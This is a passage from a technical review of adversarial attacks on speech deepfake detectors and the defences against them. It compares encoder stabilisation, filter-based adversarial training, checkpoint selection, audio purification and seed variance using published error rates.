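| All layers stabilised | 93.7 / 62.2 | 92.8 / 61.0 | 84.4 / 34.8 | 65.2 / 26.5 |
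| All layers stabilised, larger margin | 92.3 / 67.4 | 91.6 / 66.7 | 83.6 / 37.7 | 64.0 / 29.6 |
| Whole model trained on attacked recordings | 91.0 / 82.9 | 90.8 / 77.5 | 82.1 / 53.0 | 62.6 / 38.7 |

The first stage, stabilising every layer, raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 points across all 12 pairs and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The second stage, enlarging the margin, added 4.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.1. With wav2vec 2.0, the first stage reduced the average movement by 82%. The second stage left it almost unchanged, so the additional gain came from the larger margins.

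Training the whole model on attacked recordings gave higher robust accuracy but took 10.7 GPU-hours for each new task. Stabilising an encoder is done once and took 18.9 GPU-hours, and enlarging the margin took 0.37 GPU-hours per task.

These figures are averages over three training seeds, which changed only the layer weights and the classifier. Each encoder was stabilised once, so the published standard deviations do not include variation between stabilisation runs. The 46-point gain is probably too large for this to matter much, but the size of the smaller gains is less certain.

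A further experiment shows that small movements alone do not make a detector robust. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the penalty for changing clean features, the average movement fell by 93%, more than with the full method. But robust accuracy was 30.3 points lower than with the penalty, and clean accuracy 18.7 points lower. An encoder can reduce movement by giving all recordings similar features, which also shrinks the margins. In the extreme case, every recording would have the same features, so nothing would move, but the head could not tell the classes apart.

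### Why stabilising the last layer helps less

Let $r_\ell$ be the movement of layer $\ell$ after averaging over time, and $\alpha_\ell$ the layer's weight in the mixture. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so

$$\|r\|_2=\Big\|\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell r_\ell\Big\|_2\le\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\|r_\ell\|_2\le\max_\ell\|r_\ell\|_2.$$

If an attack can move each layer's output only slightly, it can move a weighted average of those outputs only slightly too, whatever weights are chosen for a later task. Stabilising only the last layer gives this guarantee only to a head that uses no other layer. For example, if a head gives a middle layer a weight of 0.8 and the last layer 0.2, and an attack moves both by 4 in the same direction, eliminating the last layer's movement still leaves the average moving by 3.2. Reducing both layers' movement to 1 would limit the average's movement to at most 1.

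In the experiments, stabilising only the last layer gave robust accuracy 21.7 points lower on average than stabilising every layer. Measurements for spoken commands fit this explanation. Mousavi and colleagues compared three versions, and the one trained on the last layer alone moved the least in that layer but the most in most earlier layers.

Other measurements also show that attacks affect the early layers. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) estimated the number of directions in which the features around a recording vary. At 30 to 40 dB, ordinary interference left this number close to its value for clean audio in WavLM, while adversarial perturbations more often raised it in the early layers.

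### What would have to hold for deepfake detection

The four tasks did not include deepfake detection. The result would carry over only if the stabilised features still separated real speech from fake by margins larger than the remaining movement, and if the attack stayed within a similar noise budget. Training against 30 dB noise gives no guarantee against a learned filter. A head more complex than a linear one could also amplify small movements itself.

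Separating real from fake may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose a fake differs from some real recording by no more than the perturbation budget, and no perturbation within this budget moves the features by more than $R$. The two feature vectors are then at most $R$ apart. If the decision boundary passes between them, their margins add up to at most $R$, so at least one is $R/2$ or less. The movement condition then cannot guarantee that both decisions stay the same under every perturbation within the budget.

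This is unlikely to matter for keywords, because noise at 30 dB does not turn one word into another. Most fakes probably also differ from any real recording by more than noise at that level. However, the trace that a detector uses may be much weaker than the overall difference, and an attacker may be able to hide it. Stabilisation could also erase the trace, because the penalty on clean features measures their average change, so losing a weak component may barely raise it. Training a detection head on a stabilised encoder could test both conjectures.

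Robustness may not carry over equally to all kinds of information. On the existing tasks, wav2vec 2.0 with both stages of the defence kept about 73% of its clean accuracy under attack when recognising keywords and spoken commands, but only about 45% when recognising speakers and emotions. The tasks also differ in difficulty and number of classes, so this does not prove that speech content is easier to protect.

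Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, compared the features from each layer of a frozen WavLM Base with jitter and shimmer, the small variations in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. The correlation with jitter rose from 0.52 at the input to the Transformer to 0.89 in its last layer, and shimmer showed the same trend. A linear detector performed best on features from the second-to-last layer, with an EER of 6.07% on ASVspoof 5. The correlations do not establish that the detector relies on these variations, which remains a conjecture.

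All seven adversarially filtered systems in ASVspoof 5 had an EER above 20% at every layer. Fakes from A09 were almost perfectly detectable from the middle layers onward, but fakes from A23, which filters the output of A09, were not. The filter may have hidden the evidence, although the two sets also differ in speakers and codecs.

The overall EER of 6.07% is hard to reconcile with these results. At the threshold that rejects 6.07% of real speech, the detector accepts more than 20% of the fakes from any system with an EER above 20%. If all sixteen systems supplied equal numbers of fakes, the seven filtered ones alone would push the overall false acceptance rate above 8.75%, when it should be 6.07%. Either the filtered systems supplied far fewer fakes than the others, or some of the figures are wrong.

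### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so earlier measurements of how far its output moves no longer apply. It can also reduce or improve robustness. In experiments by Nern and colleagues with an image encoder pretrained to resist attacks, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but reduced robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. The average movement of the encoder's output grew about ninefold. With another pretrained encoder, fine-tuning for the same task raised robust accuracy from 15.8% to 38.4%.

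It can also change which evidence a detector uses. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, studied this in XLS-R and HuBERT by recording which neurons were most active for each kind of speech. The difference between spoofed and bona fide speech gave them one direction in the space of neuron activity, $\hat r$, scaled to length 1. They did the same for other properties, such as whether a frame belongs to the silence at the start or end of a recording. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions for a property, the overlap is

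$$E=\|Q^\top\hat r\|_2^2.$$

An overlap of 0 means the property shares nothing with the difference between real and fake, and an overlap of 1 means it accounts for the whole difference. Xiao and colleagues divided $E$ by the effective number of directions to make properties comparable. The table gives the result for silence as a percentage.

| Encoder | 2019 LA | 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
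|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, frozen | 14.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned on 2019 LA | 30.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 | 18.6 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| HuBERT, frozen | 13.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| HuBERT, fine-tuned on 2019 LA | 28.0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| HuBERT, fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 | 18.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning on 2019 LA roughly doubled the overlap with silence on that corpus and raised it on all the others. Fine-tuning on the more varied ASVspoof 5 had a smaller effect. Xiao and colleagues note that part of the overlap may come from other properties correlated with silence.

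They did not attack the detectors or measure margins. A detector that relies on silence is plausibly easier to fool, because a limit on overall SNR lets an attacker concentrate noise in the quiet parts, but this is a conjecture.

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) tested the role of silence more directly. They fine-tuned three detectors with the same WavLM encoder but different heads, then replaced most of the features in silent frames with features typical of silence in real speech. At a fixed threshold, the share of fakes accepted by the detector with an AASIST head rose from 4.06% to 99.99%. With a CA-MHFA head, it rose only from 5.26% to 5.50%. The AASIST detector's EER rose by just one percentage point, to 5.08%, because the scores of real speech also increased.

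The head and the joint training therefore help determine which movements in the encoder's output matter, even when detectors start from the same encoder and have similar clean error rates. Staněk and colleagues changed the features directly, so their experiment does not show that a small change to the audio could produce the same movement.

Freezing the encoder avoids these changes, but the pretrained features may then contain too little information to detect fakes. Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders over three seeds. With an AASIST head, XLSR-53, a predecessor of XLS-R, had a clean EER of 15.1% on 2019 LA when frozen and 2.5% when fine-tuned. Frozen XEUS, an encoder pretrained on 4,057 languages, reached 2.2% with the same head. A frozen encoder can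 therefore separate real from fake speech on that corpus, but the study included no attacks and did not measure how stable the features are.

The length of fine-tuning may also matter. The 47.4% EER that Alavi measured under Malafide on ASVspoof 5 development data came from checkpoints saved around the seventh pass through the training data. With checkpoints from the first pass, the EER under attack was 18.3%, and the clean EER was about half as high, at 5.1%. Longer training on one corpus may have made the detector depend more on evidence specific to that corpus. But Alavi chose the early checkpoints partly for their resistance to a short Malafide attack, and did not measure whether the movement or the margin had changed.

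## Training detectors to resist perturbation

Adversarial training attacks a detector while it learns and teaches it to classify the altered audio correctly. This method made one small detector much harder to fool with added noise, and a version using learned filters lowered XLSR-AASIST's error under the Malafide attack. Both detectors, however, made more errors on unaltered speech. For XLSR-AASIST, using an earlier checkpoint from training without attacks may help about as much.

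### A min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training recordings. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each recording with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget $\Delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch of recordings, the researcher runs PGD against the current weights, holding them fixed, and then updates the weights on the altered recordings. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

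Random augmentation, such as RawBoost, replaces the maximum with an average over random changes.

If the maximum loss over $\Delta$ were low for a recording, no perturbation in $\Delta$ could fool the detector on it. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation and a low loss on training recordings does not ensure a low loss on new ones. Even a perfect solution would protect only against perturbations in $\Delta$.

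### Training small detectors on several attacks

*Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* trained detectors on attacked speech in 2020. Kawa and colleagues extended the idea to several attacks, using LCNN, a widely used detector with only 467,000 parameters. Training on attacked speech from the start did not converge, so they trained LCNN normally and then fine-tuned it for ten more passes through the data. At each step they attacked the speech with FGSM, PGD or FAB, or left it unaltered.

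Some attacks are harder to learn than others, so the method uses the difficult ones more often. If $w_i$ is the sampling weight of an option and $\ell_i$ the latest loss on it, the update is

$$w_i\leftarrow\tfrac15\min(\ell_i,1)+\tfrac45 w_i.$$

The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages them with fixed probabilities. The fixed probability for unaltered speech is one third, so its final probability is always at least one sixth. Without such limits, one attack soon dominated the selection, and the results were worse than with a purely random choice.

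The table gives LCNN's EER in percent before and after this training. The attacked figures are averages over three settings of each attack.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| White-box attacks | 78.7 | 12.4 |
| Attacks transferred from SpecRNet | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Attacks transferred from RawNet3 | 5.7 | 9.6 |

The training greatly improved robustness to white-box attacks, but it made the clean EER almost four times as high, a level Kawa and colleagues call "still satisfactory". It did more harm than good against the weak attacks from RawNet3, because the increase in clean error outweighed the protection.

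They tested the detector on the same kinds of attack they used in training, so the results do not show how it would perform against new ones. They also used the same seed for every training run. A different seed is unlikely to remove a gain of 66 points but could change the smaller differences between their ways of choosing attacks.

Schäfer and Ludwig applied adaptive adversarial training to several detectors, including one that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. They used FGSM, PGD, Malafide and a version of Malafide that changes the filter's length according to its success. The detectors improved only partially under attack but kept their performance on the original data.

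### Worst-case filters

Alavi trained XLSR-AASIST against filters instead of noise. As in Malafide, the centre weight of each filter is 1 and the other weights, $v$, change the speech. Alavi adds an energy limit, $\|v\|_2^2\le B$, which Malafide lacks. For sound with equal energy at all frequencies, $B=1$ corresponds to an SNR of 0 dB and $B=0.25$ to 6 dB.

Solving the inner problem fully would mean running a complete Malafide attack before every update of the detector. Alavi instead keeps a bank of eight filters with 257 weights each and improves them a little at every step. Four aim to make fakes look real, and four aim to make real speech look fake. One training step works as follows:

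1. For each recording $x$ in the batch, pick a filter $h_k$ from the bank at random and make a filtered copy, $h_k*x$.
2. Compute the detector's loss on the original and on the copy.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives gradients for the detector's weights and for the filters.
4. Change the detector's weights to lower the loss, and change the filters to raise it.
5. Reset each filter's centre weight to 1 and scale down the rest if they exceed the energy limit.

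Each filter alters both real and fake recordings but is updated using only those in its target class. If the filters aimed at fakes altered only fakes, the detector could learn to treat their sound as a sign of a fake.

The loss also contains a consistency term,

$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(e(x),\,e(h_k*x)\big)\big],$$

where $e$ is the 160-dimensional embedding that XLSR-AASIST passes to its last layer. The term penalises filters' effect on the direction of the embedding. The filters try to raise this term too, so they also search for changes that move the embedding without changing the decision.

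Each filter is applied to only a few recordings per step, so its gradient is noisy. Alavi therefore averages the gradients over recent steps. In preliminary runs without this averaging, the filters' energy never rose above 0.19, even when the limit was much higher. Each filter also has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of being reset to small random weights, which keeps the bank varied.

The detector and the filters share the backward pass, which keeps training time down. One pass through the training data takes 6.9 minutes, compared with 4.4 for the standard recipe and 6.7 for training with random filters.

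Training on any filtered speech might help, even if the filters aren't the worst possible. To test this, Alavi trained a matched control that draws a new random filter for each recording. The control has the same filter length, consistency term and number of filtered copies as the worst-case training, and each random filter uses the full energy limit. For small changes, a random filter would typically need 256 times the energy of the worst filter to shift the score as far.

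The control also differs from the bank in using each random filter only once, while a filter in the bank lasts for about 1,000 steps. To separate the effect of reusing filters from that of choosing worst-case ones, Alavi also trained with eight random filters that never changed. On ASVspoof 5 development data, this fixed bank did about as well as the worst-case bank under Malafide, but its EER was 10.3 points higher under a non-linear filter attack similar to Malacopula. Reusing the same filters may therefore account for some of the protection against Malafide.

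### Gains and costs on the test sets

The table gives mean EERs in percent over five training seeds. The figures for random and worst-case filters also average over energy limits of 0.25 and 1. "Noise" means one-step adversarial training with additive noise at 30 dB and the same consistency term.

| Training | 2019 LA, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | 2019 LA, clean | 2021 LA, clean | Unseen codecs | In-the-Wild, clean |
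|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 | 37.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Random filters | 8.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 13.2 |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1 | 27.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Noise | 6.4 | 44.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

Random filters reduced the attacked EER on 2019 LA but made almost no difference on In-the-Wild. Worst-case filters reduced it on both, but more than a quarter of decisions on attacked In-the-Wild speech were still wrong. The 28.7% given earlier for worst-case filters is the mean over ten seeds.

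The 5.1% on 2019 LA is probably too low. Alavi chose the two energy limits after seeing test results on that corpus, and five new seeds gave 7.4%. With an energy limit of 4, worst-case training gave an attacked EER of 6.9% on 2019 LA and a clean EER of 14.8% on In-the-Wild, so allowing stronger filters in training did not produce a better detector.

The normal model from the worked example helps separate the effect of the attack from the clean error. Under this model, Malafide raised the fakes' scores on In-the-Wild by 1.8 standard deviations for the standard detector, 1.6 for the one trained with random filters and 1.1 for the one trained with worst-case filters. The advantage of worst-case training therefore does not come from its clean error, which was 2.1 points higher than the standard detector's.

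The consistency term may be essential. Without it, worst-case filters had no reliable advantage over random ones on 2019 LA, and Alavi did not attack the versions trained without it on In-the-Wild. The result therefore supports combining worst-case filters with the consistency term, not using the filters alone.

Worst-case training lowered clean accuracy on every test set. On In-the-Wild, EER rose by 2.1 points, which means rejecting about 420 more real recordings and accepting about 250 more fakes. Whether worst-case training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. It gives a lower average EER once attackers filter more than about 18% of fakes, if the clean and attacked EERs are weighted by the share of fakes that are filtered. The 18% figure is a rough guide because a detector in use has one threshold for all recordings.

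Training on a narrower set of perturbations might have fewer drawbacks. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* trains a detector with a frozen Whisper encoder on both clean and attacked spectrograms. It limits the attack to 4–8 kHz, on the grounds that synthesis artefacts are concentrated there and that perturbing the whole spectrum also damages useful speech content. *SHIELD* (2025) describes an earlier method, F-SAT, which concentrates on high frequencies because attackers often exploit them. F-SAT improved accuracy on both clean and attacked audio. Such training leaves out the lower frequencies, which an attacker can use instead.

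### Why training against noise can fail against filters

Noise training lowered the EER under attack from 14.0% to 6.4% on 2019 LA, but raised it from 37.2% to 44.9% on In-the-Wild. Protection was poor partly because a Malafide filter can change speech far more than noise at 30 dB does, so its effect falls outside the range of perturbations used in training.

That explains why noise training might not help, but not why it would make a detector worse. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resistance to one kind of change can require vulnerability to another. Their proof uses a simple artificial task, in which the label is +1 or −1 and the input has two kinds of features:

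- One strong feature usually equals the label.
- Many weak features each lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

One classifier could use only the strong feature. Changing every feature by 0.06 would not affect its decision, but changing the strong feature by 2 would reverse it. Another classifier could add up the weak features. Their sum has a mean of 300 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is almost always right. Changing one feature by 2 hardly affects the sum, but changing every weak feature by 0.06 moves its mean from 300 to −300. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks.

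Training with noise may similarly lead a speech detector to rely on the broad balance between frequencies, which weak noise barely alters but a filter can easily change. This is a conjecture, since Alavi did not measure which features the detectors used.

It also leaves the improvement on 2019 LA unexplained. The change of corpus probably matters as well as the kind of perturbation. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* found a similar pattern with images. Training on FGSM examples reduced the success rate of attacks from 85.7% to 31.5% on the dataset used for training, but raised it from 53.0% to 66.1% on another dataset. The attacks were generated using undefended detectors, so an attacker with access to the defended ones might succeed more often.

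Training on one ordinary distortion also gives limited protection against others. When Müller and colleagues retrained detectors on recordings with added echo, performance on echo improved by 38.1 points, but performance on no other distortion improved by more than 3.3 points. Retraining on recordings with background music improved performance on such recordings by 12.0 points but reduced performance on autotuned speech by 12.8 points.

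The noise result should not count against all noise training, because Alavi tried only one untuned version with a single attack step. On ASVspoof 5 development data, it matched random filters under Malafide, with an EER of 33.7% for both. The test sets included no noise attacks, so it is unknown whether worst-case filter training protects against PGD.

A defender could train against noise and filters together. Tramèr and Boneh trained image models against several types of perturbation, using either every attack on each image or only the most damaging one. Error rates under attack were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for models trained against a single attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that these simple combinations can protect against some types better than others, and proposed a single PGD attack that draws on all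 of them. An attacker might still combine types, and Tramèr and Boneh showed that noise together with a small rotation can be a stronger attack than either alone.

### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

Stopping training earlier is another way to get a more robust detector, which the comparisons above don't cover. Alavi usually selects the checkpoint with the lowest EER on ASVspoof 2019 LA development data, both clean and compressed with three codecs. The fakes in this data come from the same six systems as those in the training data, so this rule can favour a detector that has become too specialised in fakes from those systems.

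In a further study, Alavi chose checkpoints using spoofing systems that were absent from training. Alavi took two groups with different speakers from the ASVspoof 5 development data, using systems A09 to A12 to help choose the checkpoint and A13 to A16 to evaluate it. The new selection rule averaged the usual validation EER, the clean EER on the first group, and the EER on that group under a short, 200-step Malafide attack.

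The table gives the attacked and clean EER on A13 to A16, in percent. The filter-trained detectors have an energy limit of 1.

| Training | Usual rule, attacked | Usual rule, clean | New rule, attacked | New rule, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 5.1 |
| Random filters | 33.7 | 13.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| Noise | 33.7 | 14.8 | 22.5 | 7.4 |

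Every kind of adversarial or filter training helped under the usual rule for choosing a training epoch. With the new rule, the standard detector had the lowest EER on both attacked and clean audio. Switching rules lowered its attacked EER by 29.1 points, almost twice the 15.7-point reduction from worst-case filter training under the usual rule. Across the study's 48 training runs, the new rule chose epoch 1.6 on average, compared with 7.1 for the usual rule.

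In image classification, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that an adversarially trained network's error under PGD attack fell to 43.2% midway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. TRADES, a more elaborate training method, had a reported error of 43.4%. Stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right point matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods they considered.

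The parallel is inexact because Rice and colleagues studied networks trained on adversarial images, while the standard XLSR-AASIST trains on no adversarial examples. Their result still shows that a poorly chosen checkpoint can make a new training method look better than it is. More data may reduce the problem. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), networks trained with 20 million generated images performed best near the end of training.

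The evidence for the new rule comes from only three seeds and from validation data, not from the test sets on which worst-case filters beat random ones. The checkpoints were chosen and the results reported on the same corpus, ASVspoof 5, so some of the gain may be specific to it. The rule also uses both a Malafide attack and unfamiliar fakes, and the results do not separate their benefits.

The standard detector's checkpoints also came from a separate 20-epoch run, because its usual 10-epoch runs had not saved the checkpoints the new rule needed. This probably matters little, because the rule selected the first epoch and the two schedules' learning rates differ by less than 6% over the first three epochs.

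Early stopping is currently a credible alternative to worst-case filter training. It adds no training time and did not raise the clean error on the unfamiliar systems, but it requires labelled fakes from systems outside the training data. Worst-case filters beat random filters by 5.7 points under the new rule, so the choice of filter may matter even with a good checkpoint. However, no test has shown that training with worst-case filters beats a well-chosen checkpoint of the standard detector. The most useful next experiment would be to attack such a checkpoint on In-the-Wild.

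### Purifying the audio

A defender who cannot retrain the detector can try to remove the perturbation before classifying the recording. Kayhan and Yan do this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. They add noise to the recording's spectrogram to mask the perturbation, then use the model to reconstruct a clean version. Too much noise would also remove the artefacts that reveal a fake, so they adjust the strength for each recording.

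The defence first purifies the recording lightly and measures how much its bona fide score drops. Light purification barely affects most unaltered recordings but tends to undo an attack. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the defence purifies the original recording strongly before the final decision. Otherwise, it passes the recording on unchanged.

The defence worked well against attacks that were not designed to counter it. Under PGD with a cap of 0.005 per sample, AASIST's EER fell from 61.9% to 4.3%, while its clean EER rose only from 1.2% to 1.8%.

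Kayhan and Yan also tested an adaptive attack that took the whole defence into account. When computing gradients, the attack treated purification as leaving the audio unchanged, and it averaged the gradients over eight random runs. AASIST's EER rose to 25.0%, compared with 64.2% without a defence. A simpler defence, rounding the audio samples more coarsely, kept the EER lower, at 16.7%. The attack kept the drop in score just below the threshold for flagging, so the defence flagged only about a third of attacked fakes, down from 93%.

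For RawGAT-ST, the adaptive attack raised the EER to 13.3% with the defence and 23.3% without it. These figures are probably too low because the attack used only 20 steps, a fifth of the number in the main tests on RawGAT-ST. Each adaptive test also used only 120 fakes and 120 real recordings.

Purification shrinks the difference between an attacked spectrogram and the original by adding noise and rescaling, but there is no formal guarantee limiting how much the remaining difference can change the score after reconstruction. The defence is also slow. With AASIST, it takes about 8 seconds for an unaltered recording and 45 for an attacked one. None of the three detectors in the study had a self-supervised encoder.

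### Verifying robustness to random changes

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, measure robustness instead of improving it. Their method estimates an upper bound on the probability that a random change to a recording, such as a filter with a random cutoff, causes the detector to misclassify it. They applied it to a detector built from wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST.

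Let $Z$ be the probability that the detector gives to the correct class after a random change. The detector is wrong if $Z<\tfrac12$. For any $t<0$, the Chernoff inequality gives

$$P(Z<\tfrac12)\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\,e^{-t/2}.$$

The expectation is unknown, so the method applies thousands of random changes and averages the results in batches. It then divides the largest batch average by 0.9 as a safety margin. A second calculation limits the probability that the resulting bound is too low. In most tests, Kushnir and colleagues required this probability to be at most one in a million.

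The test covered 300 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, all of which the detector had classified correctly. The table gives the share of these recordings for which the method certified an error probability below 1%.

| Random change | Certified recordings |
|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff from 2.5 to 3 kHz | 99% |
| High-pass filter, cutoff from 0.5 to 1 kHz | 87% |
| Pitch shift of up to 6 semitones | 61% |
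| Background noise at 15 to 30 dB | 39% |
| Room reverberation | 9% |

A low share does not prove the detector is fragile, because the bound may be loose. The figure for noise also comes from fewer samples than the others.

The guarantee covers random changes, not changes chosen by an attacker to do the most damage. With a bound of 1%, up to one setting in a hundred can still fool the detector, and an attacker needs only one. Random sampling is especially unlikely to find a filter that an attacker could learn. With 1,024 adjustable weights, a random filter with the same energy as the worst one would have to be 16 standard deviations from the mean to shift the score half as much. Kushnir and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

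## How much results change between training seeds

Training a detector involves random choices, so the same setup with a different seed produces a different detector. For detectors with self-supervised encoders, error rates usually differ between seeds by a fraction of a percentage point on clean recordings similar to the training data. On unfamiliar recordings or under attack, they can differ by several points and occasionally by tens of points, which is enough to change which of two methods looks better.

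### What the seed controls

The seed is the starting value of the generator that supplies random numbers during training. It usually determines:

- the initial weights of the detection head and any other new layers
- the order of the training recordings and the make-up of each batch
- random changes to the audio, such as where to cut a recording or how much noise to add
- dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

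Beheshti and colleagues, for example, took a random four-second piece of each recording, added reverberation to a third of the recordings and noise to a fifth, and dropped 15% of the pooled features at each training step. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small early differences can grow.

If $n$ detectors differ only in their seed and have EERs $E_1,\dots,E_n$ with mean $\bar E$, the seed standard deviation is

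$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(E_i-\bar E)^2}.$$

Some papers divide by $n$ instead, which makes the spread look smaller when there are few seeds.

Other sources of randomness need separate tests. PGD can start from a random perturbation, and Malafide starts from a random filter, so two attacks on the same detector can give different results. Hardware can also change results, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can make two runs with the same seed diverge. Wang and Yamagishi (2021) could reproduce their results in *A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection* with the same seed and GPU environment, but this doesn't guarantee the same results on other hardware.

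The choice of test recordings adds uncertainty too. With $N_b$ bona fide and $N_s$ spoofed recordings, the significance test that Wang and Yamagishi used implies a standard error of about

$$\frac12\sqrt{\mathrm{EER}\,(1-\mathrm{EER})\left(\frac1{N_b}+\frac1{N_s}\right)}.$$

An EER of 14% measured on 7,355 real and 10,000 fake recordings has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. This calculation treats recordings as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when many of them share a speaker or a synthesis system.

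Changing the training seed normally doesn't change the encoder's starting weights. Detectors built on the same size of XLS-R usually start from the same published weights, whether the encoder is then frozen or fine-tuned. Training a detector with five seeds therefore doesn't measure how much results would change if someone pretrained XLS-R again. A weakness that all five detectors share could come from that single pretraining run.

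### Early evidence from small detectors

Wang and Yamagishi trained 36 versions of LCNN on ASVspoof 2019 LA, six times each with different seeds. The versions combined three kinds of spectral features, three ways of handling recordings of different lengths and four loss functions. The best version had EERs between 1.92% and 3.10%, and the least stable ranged from 4.26% to 14.86%. The gap between the best and worst runs of one version could be larger than the gap between versions.

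Comparing single runs can be misleading. In their results, the best version averaged 2.44% over its six runs, while a version with the same features and loss but a fixed input length averaged 2.71%. In 10 of the 36 possible pairs of runs, the fixed-length version did better.

The spread between seeds also depends on details of the model. One LCNN version first compressed the spectrogram with a trainable layer, and its EER ranged from 2.37% to 4.37%. Without that layer, the same network's EER ranged from 8.25% to 69.77%.

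Choosing the seed that does best on development data may not help. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) trained LCNN detectors with six seeds on recordings that mix real and fake speech. In one version, the seed with the highest EER on development data (5.49%) had the lowest on evaluation data (5.83%).

Jung and colleagues found that RawGAT-ST's EER varied between 1.19% and 2.06% depending on the seed. Over three seeds, RawGAT-ST averaged 1.39% and AASIST averaged 1.13%, a gap less than a third as wide as RawGAT-ST's range. That range must include other runs, because three runs averaging 1.39% with a minimum of 1.19% cannot include one at 2.06%.

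When Jung and colleagues compared AASIST with other published systems, they used its best run, which had an EER of 0.83%. *Audio Anti-spoofing Using a Simple Attention Module and Joint Optimization* (2022) cites Wang and Yamagishi's finding but reports only the best of three runs. Tak and colleagues also reported the best of three for XLSR-AASIST. If EERs follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. Comparing it with a single run of another method therefore favours the method that was run three times.

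### Clean results with self-supervised encoders

Pretrained encoders have not removed this variation. Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki (2025), in *Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA*, trained one recipe with five seeds. Their detector combines an AASIST head with XLSR-53. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two much smaller matrices:

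$$W'=W+AB.$$

Training changes only $A$, $B$ and the head, about 2 million weights here. The table gives the clean EER in percent. FakeAVCeleb is a collection of real and faked celebrity videos.

| Seed | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.35 | 5.24 | 4.41 | 9.82 | 2.53 |
| 42 | 0.37 | 4.95 | 3.44 | 9.67 | 2.42 |
| 999 | 0.65 | 7.45 | 4.87 | 10.70 | 9.57 |
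| 123 | 0.35 | 10.79 | 5.51 | 13.66 | 11.16 |
| 555 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 4.27 | 7.24 | 1.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 2.45 | 0.76 | 2.31 | 4.61 |

Seed 123 did almost as well as any other on 2019 LA but had the highest EER on all four other test sets, so testing only on 2019 LA would have given no reason to reject it.

In *GLAD*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger spread in some detectors. They compared their own detector, also called GLAD, which combines XLS-R and WavLM, with eleven others. One of these, WaveSP, had an EER of 8.67% on In-the-Wild in their main comparison. When they repeated the training with several seeds, its mean EER was 27.78%, with a standard deviation of 18.24 points. They do not state how many seeds they used for detectors other than GLAD. If they used three for WaveSP, and the 8.67% run was one of them, the other two runs had EERs of about 30%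 and 45%.

Averaging over several training seeds reverses the ranking of WaveSP and the XLSR-Conformer & TCM detector on In-the-Wild. In the main comparison, WaveSP had the lower error rate, 8.67% against 10.54%. Averaged over seeds, its error rate was 27.78%, compared with 10.41% for XLSR-Conformer & TCM.

GLAD was more stable, with a mean of 5.91% and a standard deviation of 0.61 points over three seeds. Its figures in the main comparison were better than its three-seed means on all five test sets, so they were somewhat lucky. Its lead on In-the-Wild is still convincing, since no other detector averaged below 10%.

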